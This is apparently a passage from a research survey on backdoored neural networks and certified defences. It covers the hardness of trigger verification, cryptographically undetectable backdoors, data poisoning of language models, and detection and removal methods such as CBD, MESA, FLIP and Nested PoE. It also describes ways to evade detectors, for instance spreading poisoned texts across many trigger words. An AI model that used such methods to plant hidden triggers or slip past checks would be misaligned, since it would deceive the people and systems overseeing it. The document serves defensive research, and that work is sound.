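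Pham and Sun ran the success-rate test on six of the small networks. Using sets of five images, they ruled out triggers with a 90% success rate for all ten targets in three networks and for nine targets in a fourth, which took about half an hour to eight hours per network. Ruling out triggers with an 80% success rate was harder because more than 67% of the sets then have to be safe, and more of the checks ran out of time.

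In one network trained only on clean data, the method found patches that made it classify at least 80% of images as the target digit, for targets 2 and 5. Pham and Sun suggest that these patches are universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that mislead a network on most inputs. Such a verifier therefore cannot distinguish an attacker's trigger from one that arises without an attack, but a user would want to know about both.

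The guarantee covers only a patch that looks the same and sits in the same place on every image, not triggers that vary with the input. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), formal verifiers also fail on networks with more than about 10 million parameters, either running out of time or giving bounds that are far too loose. The same survey notes that a malicious compiler can insert a backdoor after the proof, when it converts the network into a program. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes backdoors that depend on the numerical precision of the computer running the network, so a proof about the theoretical network may not hold for the deployed one.

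### How hard is the problem in general?

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, September 2026) proves that deciding whether a trigger exists is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. The proof covers networks with ReLU neurons, the most common type, and patches whose pixels take a finite number of values.

Many hard questions have answers that are easy to check, and these questions belong to the class NP. For example, running the network once shows whether a proposed patch works on one image. One run can't show that a patch works on every image, because the defender still has to rule out an image on which it fails. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions with this extra step, which ask whether something exists that works in all cases. A complete problem is at least as hard as any other in its class.

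Wurm's proof turns logic puzzles into networks. For example, in a puzzle with the clauses "a or b" and "a or not b", the patch sets a and the rest of the image sets b. The network counts the true clauses and outputs the target class if the count is below 1.5. Setting a to false makes exactly one clause true whatever b is, so that patch is a trigger. Setting a to true makes both clauses true, so that patch fails. A fast method for finding triggers in all such networks would therefore also solve every puzzle about whether some choice of a works for all choices of b.

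Therefore, no method can settle the question for every network with a manageable number of ordinary robustness checks unless the "polynomial hierarchy", a series of increasingly hard problem classes, collapses. Most complexity theorists doubt that it does. Pham and Sun avoid this difficulty by sampling, which makes their answer statistical. For a fixed list of images, anyone can check a proposed patch by running the network on each of them, which puts the question back in NP.

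Σ₂ᵖ-completeness is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that typical networks are hard to verify. A network built to encode a logic puzzle may have little in common with one trained to read digits. Wurm notes that a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem can still have easy cases, and the networks Pham and Sun verified are examples.

Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard when pixels can take any real value. The proof fails in that case because a patch can set the variable a to one half, which makes both "a" and "not a" false. Wurm suggests this may explain why searches over continuous values sometimes report triggers in clean models. This explanation seems less likely for ordinary images, since one of the 256 brightness levels is within 0.2% of the halfway point.

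### Certifying the detector instead

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) certifies which attacks its detector is certain to flag when it inspects a finished model, a weaker guarantee than proof that the model has no triggers. The guarantee allows the attacker to control the whole training process, but it covers only attacks with a single trigger and a single target class.

The detector takes one image from each class, makes 1,024 copies of it with random noise added, and records how often the model predicts each class. It then averages these shares over the images and keeps the largest average, called the local dominant probability. In a clean model with ten classes, the noisy copies of each image mostly keep that image's class, so every average is close to 10%. In a backdoored model, if the trigger is faint and still works under noise, the target class occupies much of the space around every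 image. If the model predicted the target class for 40% of the copies of the nine other images and for all copies of the target class's own image, the local dominant probability would be 46%.

To set the threshold for suspicion, the defender trains clean "shadow" models on a small trusted dataset and computes the same statistic for each. The defender then uses conformal prediction, which judges a new value by its rank among known ones. With 100 shadow models and a significance level of 5%, the detector raises an alarm if the inspected model scores higher than at least 95 of them. Models trained on so little data sometimes score unusually high, so the defender may treat the top 20 as outliers, in which case the inspected model only has to score higher than 76 to raise an alarm.

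Let s be the threshold, σ the noise level and Δ the size of the trigger. Let π be the share of noisy copies that go to the target class when an image carries the trigger, for whichever of the images has the lowest share. Detection is certain if

Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s)).

This follows from the limit given earlier for randomized smoothing. If removing the trigger leaves the target's share above s on every image, the average is above s too. With s = 40%, a trigger with π = 90% is certain to cause an alarm up to a size Δ of 1.53σ, but one with π = 50% only up to 0.25σ. The defender doesn't know Δ or π for a suspect model, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the model is free of triggers.

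A detector that always raised an alarm would catch every attack, so Xiang and colleagues also bound the rate of false alarms. They assume that properly trained clean models tend to score no higher than the shadow models, an assumption that held in their experiments. With 100 shadow models, the bound averages about 6% if the defender keeps them all, but about 25% if the defender discards the 20 highest-scoring ones.

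The table gives the results with a fifth of the shadow models discarded. Each cell shows the share of attacks detected, followed by the share for which the theorem guaranteed detection.

| Trigger | Traffic signs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint random pattern | 100% / 98% | 100% / 84% | 98% / 98% |
| Chessboard pattern | 95% / 85% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Blended pattern | 95% / 35% | 90% / 80% | 60% / 40% |
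| BadNets square | 90% / 15% | 95% / 65% | 75% / 25% |

The first row is the most favourable, because Xiang and colleagues limited these triggers to a size of 0.75 and reported results at the best noise level. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, the corresponding figures were 72% and 40%. The other rows use a noise level chosen from the shadow models alone. The detector raised no false alarms on traffic signs or house numbers, but it flagged 25% of clean CIFAR-10 models in the tests for the last three rows. Keeping all the shadow models removed those false alarms but reduced guaranteed detection of BadNets from 25% to 5%.

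Xiang and colleagues hope that detection and certified training will together cover all attacks, so that a backdoor is "either strong enough to be detected or weak enough to be disabled". For faint triggers, the formula supports the claim that strong backdoors can be detected, since a more reliable trigger has a higher π. To test whether weak ones can be disabled, they used WaNet, which warps each image slightly. Their detector missed it, but randomized smoothing quickly reduced its success rate with little loss of accuracy.

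A bright patch is a reliable trigger, but it can be too large for the detection theorem to cover, which is why the figures for BadNets are low, and too large for certified training with random noise to handle.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker who trains the model can plant backdoors that are impossible to detect in any reasonable amount of time, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

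Their first construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a small circuit that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit changes the classifier's answer. For example, a bank's loan model could approve any application in which the last digits of certain numbers form a valid signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

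Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Pham and Sun's question also doesn't cover this trigger, because each input needs its own signature and no single patch works for all. However, someone who examines the weights might notice the circuit, so undetectability is guaranteed only in the "black-box" setting, where users can only query the model. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra have since built a version for image classifiers (*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, 2025).

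The second construction is "white-box", meaning it stays hidden even from a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer has random weights and cosine neurons, and only the output layer is trained. The attacker draws the first layer's weights from a special distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the answer. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems, whose presumed difficulty is the basis of much of post-quantum cryptography. A similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data.

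In the white-box construction, the attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Certificates against poisoning do not help because no training example has changed. A client who outsources training would need proof that the trainer used the right algorithm and genuinely random numbers. Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that it computes the same answers but gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

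The result also limits verification. Suppose a training method produced networks robust to small input changes, and an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in them. A fast verifier that never certified a backdoored network would also have to fail to certify almost all the clean ones. Otherwise it could be used to tell the two apart, which the proof rules out.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box constructions need a single hidden layer with weights from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models do not have. Anyone who sees one input with and without the trigger can also work out the key and reuse it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the cosine construction, an attacker without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs stronger than the backdoor's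 own.

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the white-box result to deep networks whose first layer is random, fixed and much narrower than the input. The attacker picks a secret pattern and draws first-layer weights that almost cancel it, so adding the pattern to any input barely changes the output. Even with unlimited computing power, a detector can do only slightly better than guessing, and its advantage shrinks as the first layer gets narrower relative to the input. The result requires that the later layers neither amplify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor makes the network produce nearly the same output for two different inputs, but it does not move inputs into a chosen class.

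### Defending without detection

A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a form of randomized smoothing, which removes the effect of any trigger much smaller than the noise it adds. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) object in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a malicious trainer can also corrupt the model's answers for every input near a chosen one.

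An alternative is to query the model at random points far from the suspect input. For example, suppose a program adds numbers correctly on 85% of random inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each query looks random, so the program is unlikely to fail on it even if it always fails on x + y. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most frequent answer makes an error very unlikely.

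This works because addition has a known structure that links the answer for one input to the answers for others. The proofs for machine learning require similar structure, such as true labels that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. The proofs require no assumptions about the suspect model, but nobody has shown that photographs or sentences have labels of this kind.

Another option is to detect the trigger when it arrives as an input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the trigger is one randomly chosen input. The attacker must change the model's answer on that input while changing at most a share ε of all answers. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to tell which.

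With unlimited computing power, the defender can almost always win if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible way. The defender collects a few random inputs with the model's answers, uses them to learn to predict the model's answer on the suspect input, and repeats this with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the model, the input is probably the trigger. The strategy is fast whenever models of that type are easy to learn from examples. Christiano and colleagues prove, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast strategy exists for general circuits of moderate size. They also require the attack to work for a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose the trigger freely would win too easily.

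All these impossibility results give the attacker more power than poisoning does. Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) that an attacker who can only supply labelled examples cannot plant a trigger rule that is easy to install but infeasible to reconstruct. The attack works only if training can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

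Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attack's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples. When recovering the rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. The theorem assumes that the defender already has inputs correctly labelled as triggered or not, which may be hard to obtain if triggers are rare. It also concerns reconstructing the rule, so it does not show that a defender can detect the backdoor.

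## What is left of a guarantee when coverage is incomplete?

Every certificate applies to a stated set of attacks. Outside that set, the prediction may be just as stable, or a single further change may overturn it, and the proof does not show which. *Position* (2025), a paper on the relation between certified robustness and security, points out that most defences try to make attacks harder, while certification only measures how much an attacker must change to alter the prediction.

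### Just outside the set

In the comparison with BagFlip, PECAN's certificates covered changes to at most one feature of the test input. If each colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph counts as one feature, a single pixel has three, so the certificates do not cover a trigger that recolours one whole pixel, let alone the 3×3 patch of 27 features that Qiao and colleagues planted.

The protection can also end abruptly as the changes get larger. A network could answer "aeroplane" whenever all 27 values of a patch match the trigger exactly, and otherwise ignore the patch. In a photograph where none of the values match, changing up to 26 of them cannot activate the backdoor, but setting all 27 to the trigger's values always does. A proof for up to 26 changed values could therefore be correct even though the trigger works every time. Real backdoors are usually less exact, but a defender cannot rely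 on that.

Zhang and colleagues' definition covers the patch if the defender raises the limit to 27 features. However, it then also covers every scattered change to 27 values, which makes it harder to prove that a sub-model's answer is stable.

Sets of allowed attacks can also differ in shape. RAB limits the total distance an attacker can move all the training images together, while Rose and Oprea limit the number of changed images and the change to each. To compare the two, Rose and Oprea convert their limits into a total that contains every attack they allow. If the attacker may change 260 images by 1 each, the total is √260, or about 16. RAB must then also cover an attacker who changes one image by 16, or all 13,007 images by 0.14 each. These extra attacks may explain part of RAB's poor result in that comparison.

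A certificate can cover a larger set of attacks without becoming weaker. BagFlip counts a changed label as one more changed feature, so to cover one changed feature and a changed label, it must allow any two changes, including two changed features with the correct label. Rose and Oprea found that the resulting certificates were identical to their own for the smaller set, which leaves out that last case.

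### Attackers who choose their inputs

Suppose a malware detector has a certified accuracy of 60%. The other 40% of files include some that the detector misclassifies without an attack, some that an attack could cause it to misclassify, and some that it would still classify correctly under attack, but without a proof.

If files arrive at random, an attack within the limits can leave at most 40% of them misclassified. But a malware author chooses which file to send. If each of five versions of a program independently has a 40% chance of lacking a certificate, the chance that at least one lacks a certificate is 92%.

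*Position* argues that an attacker who can see the certificates has an advantage over one who faces an uncertified model, because the certificates show which inputs to target. Keeping them secret may not help. Partition voting requires training that gives the same model every time, so an attacker with the same data, code and random seeds can compute the certificates independently. The defender can refuse to answer without a certificate, but then the uncovered inputs get no answer. *Position* also warns that an organisation that trusts its certificates may see no need for other security measures.

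### A floor, not a forecast

Because certified accuracy is only a lower limit, subtracting it from 100% does not predict how often a particular attack will succeed. Pei and colleagues compared certified accuracy with measured accuracy on HSOL, the collection of normal and toxic texts, using seven groups of words:

| Trigger words | Certified, 10% relabelled | Measured, 10% relabelled | Certified, labels unchanged | Measured, labels unchanged |
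|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.2% | 92.8% | 64.2% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 32.2% | 83.2% | 40.0% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 76.8% | 15.3% | 87.3% |

The TextGuard paper explains the gap between certified and measured accuracy by the fact that the certificate covers arbitrary attacks, while the measurement covers one. But the certified figures are also for the strict version of TextGuard, while the measured ones are for a variant that has no certificate. With 10% of the training texts relabelled, the strict version classifies only 76.1% of texts correctly even without a trigger. Its accuracy against the worst one-word trigger must therefore lie between the certified 56.2% and 76.1%, well below the 92.8% measured for the variant.

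The measured attack success rate also depends on the attacker's effort. When Pei and colleagues chose three trigger words that fell into three different groups, it rose from 9.7% to 23.2% with relabelled texts and from 8.7% to 12.7% with unchanged labels. The certificate already allows for this choice of words, so the certified accuracy stays the same.

### Giving up the proof for accuracy

The TextGuard variant used for the measured figures still trains each sub-model on fragments of the text, but it keeps the words in their original order and gives every sub-model the whole text at test time. A sub-model that never trained on the trigger word will probably be unaffected by it, but the proof no longer holds because the trigger word now reaches every sub-model.

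The second change is to split up only the words that look suspicious. The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the untrusted data, removes each word from each training text in turn, and measures how much the classifier's internal features change. The five words with the largest effect count as influential for that text. Any word influential in at least K texts counts as suspicious. Each suspicious word goes into a single group, while all other words go into every group. If the defender misses a trigger word, every sub-model trains on it.

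Pei and colleagues tested this variant with nine groups on film reviews (SST-2) and news articles, and seven on HSOL. The table shows attack success rates when the attacker had poisoned and relabelled 10% of the training texts:

| Data | Defence | Nonsense word | Fixed sentence | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | None | 100% | 100% | 89.1% |
| | TextGuard variant | 15.7% | 19.1% | 35.4% |
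| HSOL | None | 99.8% | 100% | 98.2% |
| | TextGuard variant | 12.1% | 10.4% | 44.2% |
| AG's News | None | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| | TextGuard variant | 1.6% | 1.3% | 33.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary texts was between 89% and 92%, a loss of at most about five percentage points. Most of these attacks are outside the strict version's certificate, because they use too many trigger words or may delete words from the text. The paraphrasing attack became stronger with more poisoning, and its success rate on HSOL rose to 59.9% when the attacker poisoned 20% of the texts.

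Giving each sub-model the whole test text produced much of the improvement. Without this step, accuracy on HSOL fell to about 82%, and the success rates of the three attacks rose to 22.0%, 78.3% and 87.4%. A step that invalidates the proof can therefore make a defence more effective against known attacks, probably because each sub-model receives more genuine text to offset the trigger.

The choice of K involves a similar trade-off. When Pei and colleagues raised K from 0, which treats every word as a possible trigger, to 50, accuracy on HSOL rose from about 87% to 93%. The nonsense-word attack's success rate fell from 20.5% to 12.8%, but the paraphrasing attack's rose from 32.7% to 47.3%.

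In their attack on the grouping, they did not try to keep trigger words off the suspect list. With K at 20, an attacker who poisoned 582 HSOL texts could divide them among 31 nonsense words, so that no word appeared in more than 19 texts and none became a suspect. The model would have few examples from which to learn each trigger, so the attack might fail, but no proof rules out its success.

### Removing a backdoor with some of its triggers

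MESA's removal experiments show how much incomplete coverage can achieve in practice. Qiao and colleagues started with the 512 black-and-white 3×3 patterns and discarded those that were rotations, reflections or colour inversions of others. They planted each of the remaining 51 in a separate network, then used MESA to generate triggers for that network. To remove the backdoor, they trained the network for ten more passes on 8,000 images, all correctly labelled, with generated triggers on about 1% of them. They then tested the original trigger on 2,000 other images.

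Before retraining, the original triggers had success rates of 92.3% to 99.8%. Retraining with triggers from the generator, at a threshold of 0.9, cut the average to 3.4%, and the worst result was 5.9%. Retraining with the original trigger, which a defender would not normally have, gave an average of 2.4%. Retraining with a single recovered trigger worked about as well on some patterns, but results varied greatly between runs, and the worst was over 51%. Accuracy on clean images did not fall noticeably.

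Even the original trigger did not remove the backdoor completely. The network classified 95% of clean images correctly before the attack, so if its mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes, it would assign only about 0.6% of images from other classes to the target class.

The figures for the threshold of 0.9 are also a best case, because Qiao and colleagues found that threshold to be best by testing the original trigger, which a defender facing a real attack cannot do. They therefore recommend mixing the generators. The attack's success rate stayed below 9.1% on all 51 patterns, both for the mixture and for each threshold they tried on its own.

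The mixture does not necessarily work better than one generator, because removing the backdoor only requires patches close enough to the original trigger. If one generator already produces them, the others take up training that it could have used. In an equal mixture of three, only a third of the patches would come from the useful generator. The mixture does protect against a badly chosen threshold, such as one too high for the original trigger.

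Qiao and colleagues' defence cannot correct for a wrong guess about the trigger's size, because each generator outputs exactly 27 numbers, enough for a 3×3 colour patch, while a 4×4 patch needs 48. They suggest also giving every pixel a transparency value, so that a generator for large patches could produce smaller ones in any shape.

These tests used only the original trigger. Other patches that worked on the backdoored network might still work after retraining, and an attacker who obtained the repaired network could search for them just as the defender did.

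### How close must a recovered trigger be?

One theorem connects the quality of a recovered trigger to the success of the repair. It applies to federated learning, where a server sends a shared model to many clients, each client trains it on private data, and the server combines the results. A malicious client can plant a backdoor through its own training. In *FLIP*, by Zhang, Tao and colleagues, the honest clients search the shared model for triggers, paste these on their own images, and train on the altered images with the correct labels.

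The theorem covers one training step with one honest and one malicious client. The model is logistic regression, which has a single layer and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the input values. Let z be an input with the recovered trigger, and let ε be the unknown difference between the recovered trigger and the real one. The input with the real trigger is then z − ε. For any rival of the attacker's target class, let w be the change that the extra training makes to the rival's weights, minus the change it makes to the target's weights. The rival gains on the target, or at least keeps level, if

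w · (z − ε) ≥ 0.

If each value of the recovered trigger is wrong by at most α, the worst case is that every value is wrong by exactly α in the harmful direction. This reduces the left side by α times the sum of the absolute values in w. The condition therefore holds for every error up to

α = (w · z) / Σ|w_v|,

where w_v is the entry of w for input value v. With only two input values, z = (0.8, 0.2) and w = (2, −1), the limit is 1.4 / 3, or about 0.47.

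If the condition holds for every rival class, the extra training cannot make the model more confident in the attacker's label. The limit α thus acts like a certified radius around the recovered trigger. The published formula needs a small correction because it takes a minimum over all classes, including the target. The resulting bound cannot be above zero, and when it is zero, the formula for α becomes zero divided by zero. Computing α separately for each rival class and taking the smallest value avoids this.

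The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a recovered trigger outside this limit may still help, but the theorem doesn't guarantee whether it will. The defender cannot check whether the condition holds, because measuring ε requires the real trigger. Even when it does hold, the theorem doesn't show how far the model's confidence falls. If confidence in the attacker's label dropped from 99% to 90%, the attack would still succeed.

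FLIP therefore also rejects any prediction with a confidence below a threshold, which the experiments set at 30% or 40%. The main tests used convolutional networks and 100 clients, of which ten took part in each round, four of them malicious. The theorem does not cover this setting. The table shows attack success rates when the attackers took part in every round:

| Data | No defence | Extra training only | Threshold only | Both |
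|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 22.4% | 51.8% | 1.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 30.7% | 98.5% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 52.5% | 83.1% | 22.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the full defence reduced accuracy from 77.8% to 71.3%. Krum, an earlier defence that keeps the client update most similar to the others, had a slightly lower attack success rate (18.8%) but an accuracy of only 40.3%. In a separate test with logistic regression and two clients, as in the theorem, FLIP reduced the attack success rate from 63.8% to 4.9%.

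Zhang, Tao and colleagues also tested FLIP against attackers who know about it, recover triggers in the same way as the honest clients and use them to poison their own data. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was only 14.0%, but the attackers still did damage, because accuracy fell to 60.1%.

### Several kinds of trigger at once

A defence that covers one kind of trigger may be of little use if the attacker plants several. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) put ten kinds of trigger into CIFAR-10 at once, including a single pixel, a checkerboard patch, a wave pattern across the whole image and a slight warping that differed from image to image. Each appeared in 1% of the training images. When all ten had the same target class, their average success rate across four types of network was 98.5%, and accuracy on clean images was 95.7%.

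The triggers hardly interfered with each other. On one type of network, their average success rate was about 98% whether Li and colleagues planted them together or separately. Each trigger had ten times as many poisoned images when planted alone. With ten poisoned images per trigger, the average fell to 33.3%, but the strongest trigger still worked 90.3% of the time.

Li and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with five existing methods and 500 clean images. Fine-tuning continues training on the clean images. The two pruning methods remove neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, and distillation makes the network imitate a fine-tuned copy. The Anti-Backdoor Model makes use of interactions between triggers. The table shows the average success rate that remained:

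| Removal method | One target class | Each class moved to the next | Random target classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.9% | 70.3% | 86.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 65.1% | 64.3% | 80.1% |
| Neural attention distillation | 30.8% | 53.5% | 62.9% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 9.7% | 67.5% | 79.1% |
| Anti-Backdoor Model | 23.7% | 49.3% | 68.1% |

An average across triggers can hide one that the defence misses. With one target class, adversarial neuron pruning reduced the success rate of the single-pixel trigger to zero, but the wave pattern still worked on 42.9% of images, so an attacker who had planted both would use the wave.

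Detection also became much harder when the triggers had different targets. Neural Cleanse looks for one class that an unusually small trigger can reach, so no class stands out if every class has a backdoor. CBD's guarantee would not apply either, because it assumes a single trigger and a single target. Li and colleagues combined a removal method with one that exposes backdoors by unlearning. In preliminary tests, this reduced attack success to 3% or less and kept accuracy above 90%.

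Planting the triggers one after another instead often weakened the earlier ones. The success rate of the single-pixel trigger fell from 91.9% to 2.5% after two more triggers were added. The checkerboard trigger's success rate had fallen to 45%, but it returned to 100% after a trigger with a similar pattern was added. A low success rate after further training therefore does not prove that a backdoor is permanently gone.

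A certificate holds for any number of trigger types if the whole attack stays within its limits. For a vote over partitions, the limit is on the number of poisoned examples, whatever triggers they carry. TextGuard's limit applies to the total number of different words in all the triggers, so a mixture uses it up faster. For changes to the test input, the set of permitted changes must include every trigger in the mixture. A limit of nine changed pixels covers the single-pixel trigger, but not the wave or warping triggers.

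Nested PoE, the text defence in which small models learn the triggers so that the main model does not, has no certificate, but Graf and colleagues built it for mixtures. In their tests, the attackers used rare words, a fixed sentence and an unusual sentence structure, and in some cases also a distinctive writing style. Before the main training, each small model practised recognising one kind of trigger, using examples that differed from the attacker's. The datasets were film reviews (SST-2), social-media posts (OffensEval) and questions in six categories (TREC). The table shows attack success rates, and its last column shows how often a model trained on clean data made the same mistake:

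| Data | Triggers | No defence | Nested PoE | Without practice | Clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Three kinds | 94.8% | 26.0% | 19.7% | 17.5% |
| | Style alone | 86.4% | 61.3% | 81.1% | 17.4% |
| | All four | 90.0% | 44.7% | 69.0% | 16.8% |
| OffensEval | Three kinds | 98.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| | Style alone | 84.1% | 0.6% | 48.5% | 0.8% |
| | All four | 90.8% | 43.6% | 34.9% | 1.0% |
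| TREC | Three kinds | 100% | 11.3% | 76.8% | 3.4% |
| | Style alone | 59.6% | 28.8% | 57.9% | 2.0% |
| | All four | 86.2% | 10.8% | 70.2% | 6.4% |

A defence that works against each part of an attack is not guaranteed to work against the parts combined. On OffensEval, the defence almost eliminated the three-trigger mixture and the style trigger when they were used separately, but an attack combining all four triggers succeeded 43.6% of the time.

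Graf and colleagues infer that Nested PoE can also reduce the effect of unseen triggers, because it sometimes did better than clean training. The results without practice give only mixed support for this. They were no worse than those with practice for the three-way mixture on SST-2 and OffensEval, but far worse on TREC, where a trigger based on sentence structure alone succeeded 99.8% of the time, compared with 4.2% after practice.

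A defender who has never seen the triggers also has trouble recognising a partial defence. Nested PoE chooses its settings using training examples that it treats as poisoned because the small models are confident about them and the main model is not. If the small models have learned only the rare words, these examples will all contain rare words, and the defence will look successful on them. Graf and colleagues therefore also compare how many examples each setting identifies as poisoned, since an unusually low number suggests that the small models missed some triggers.
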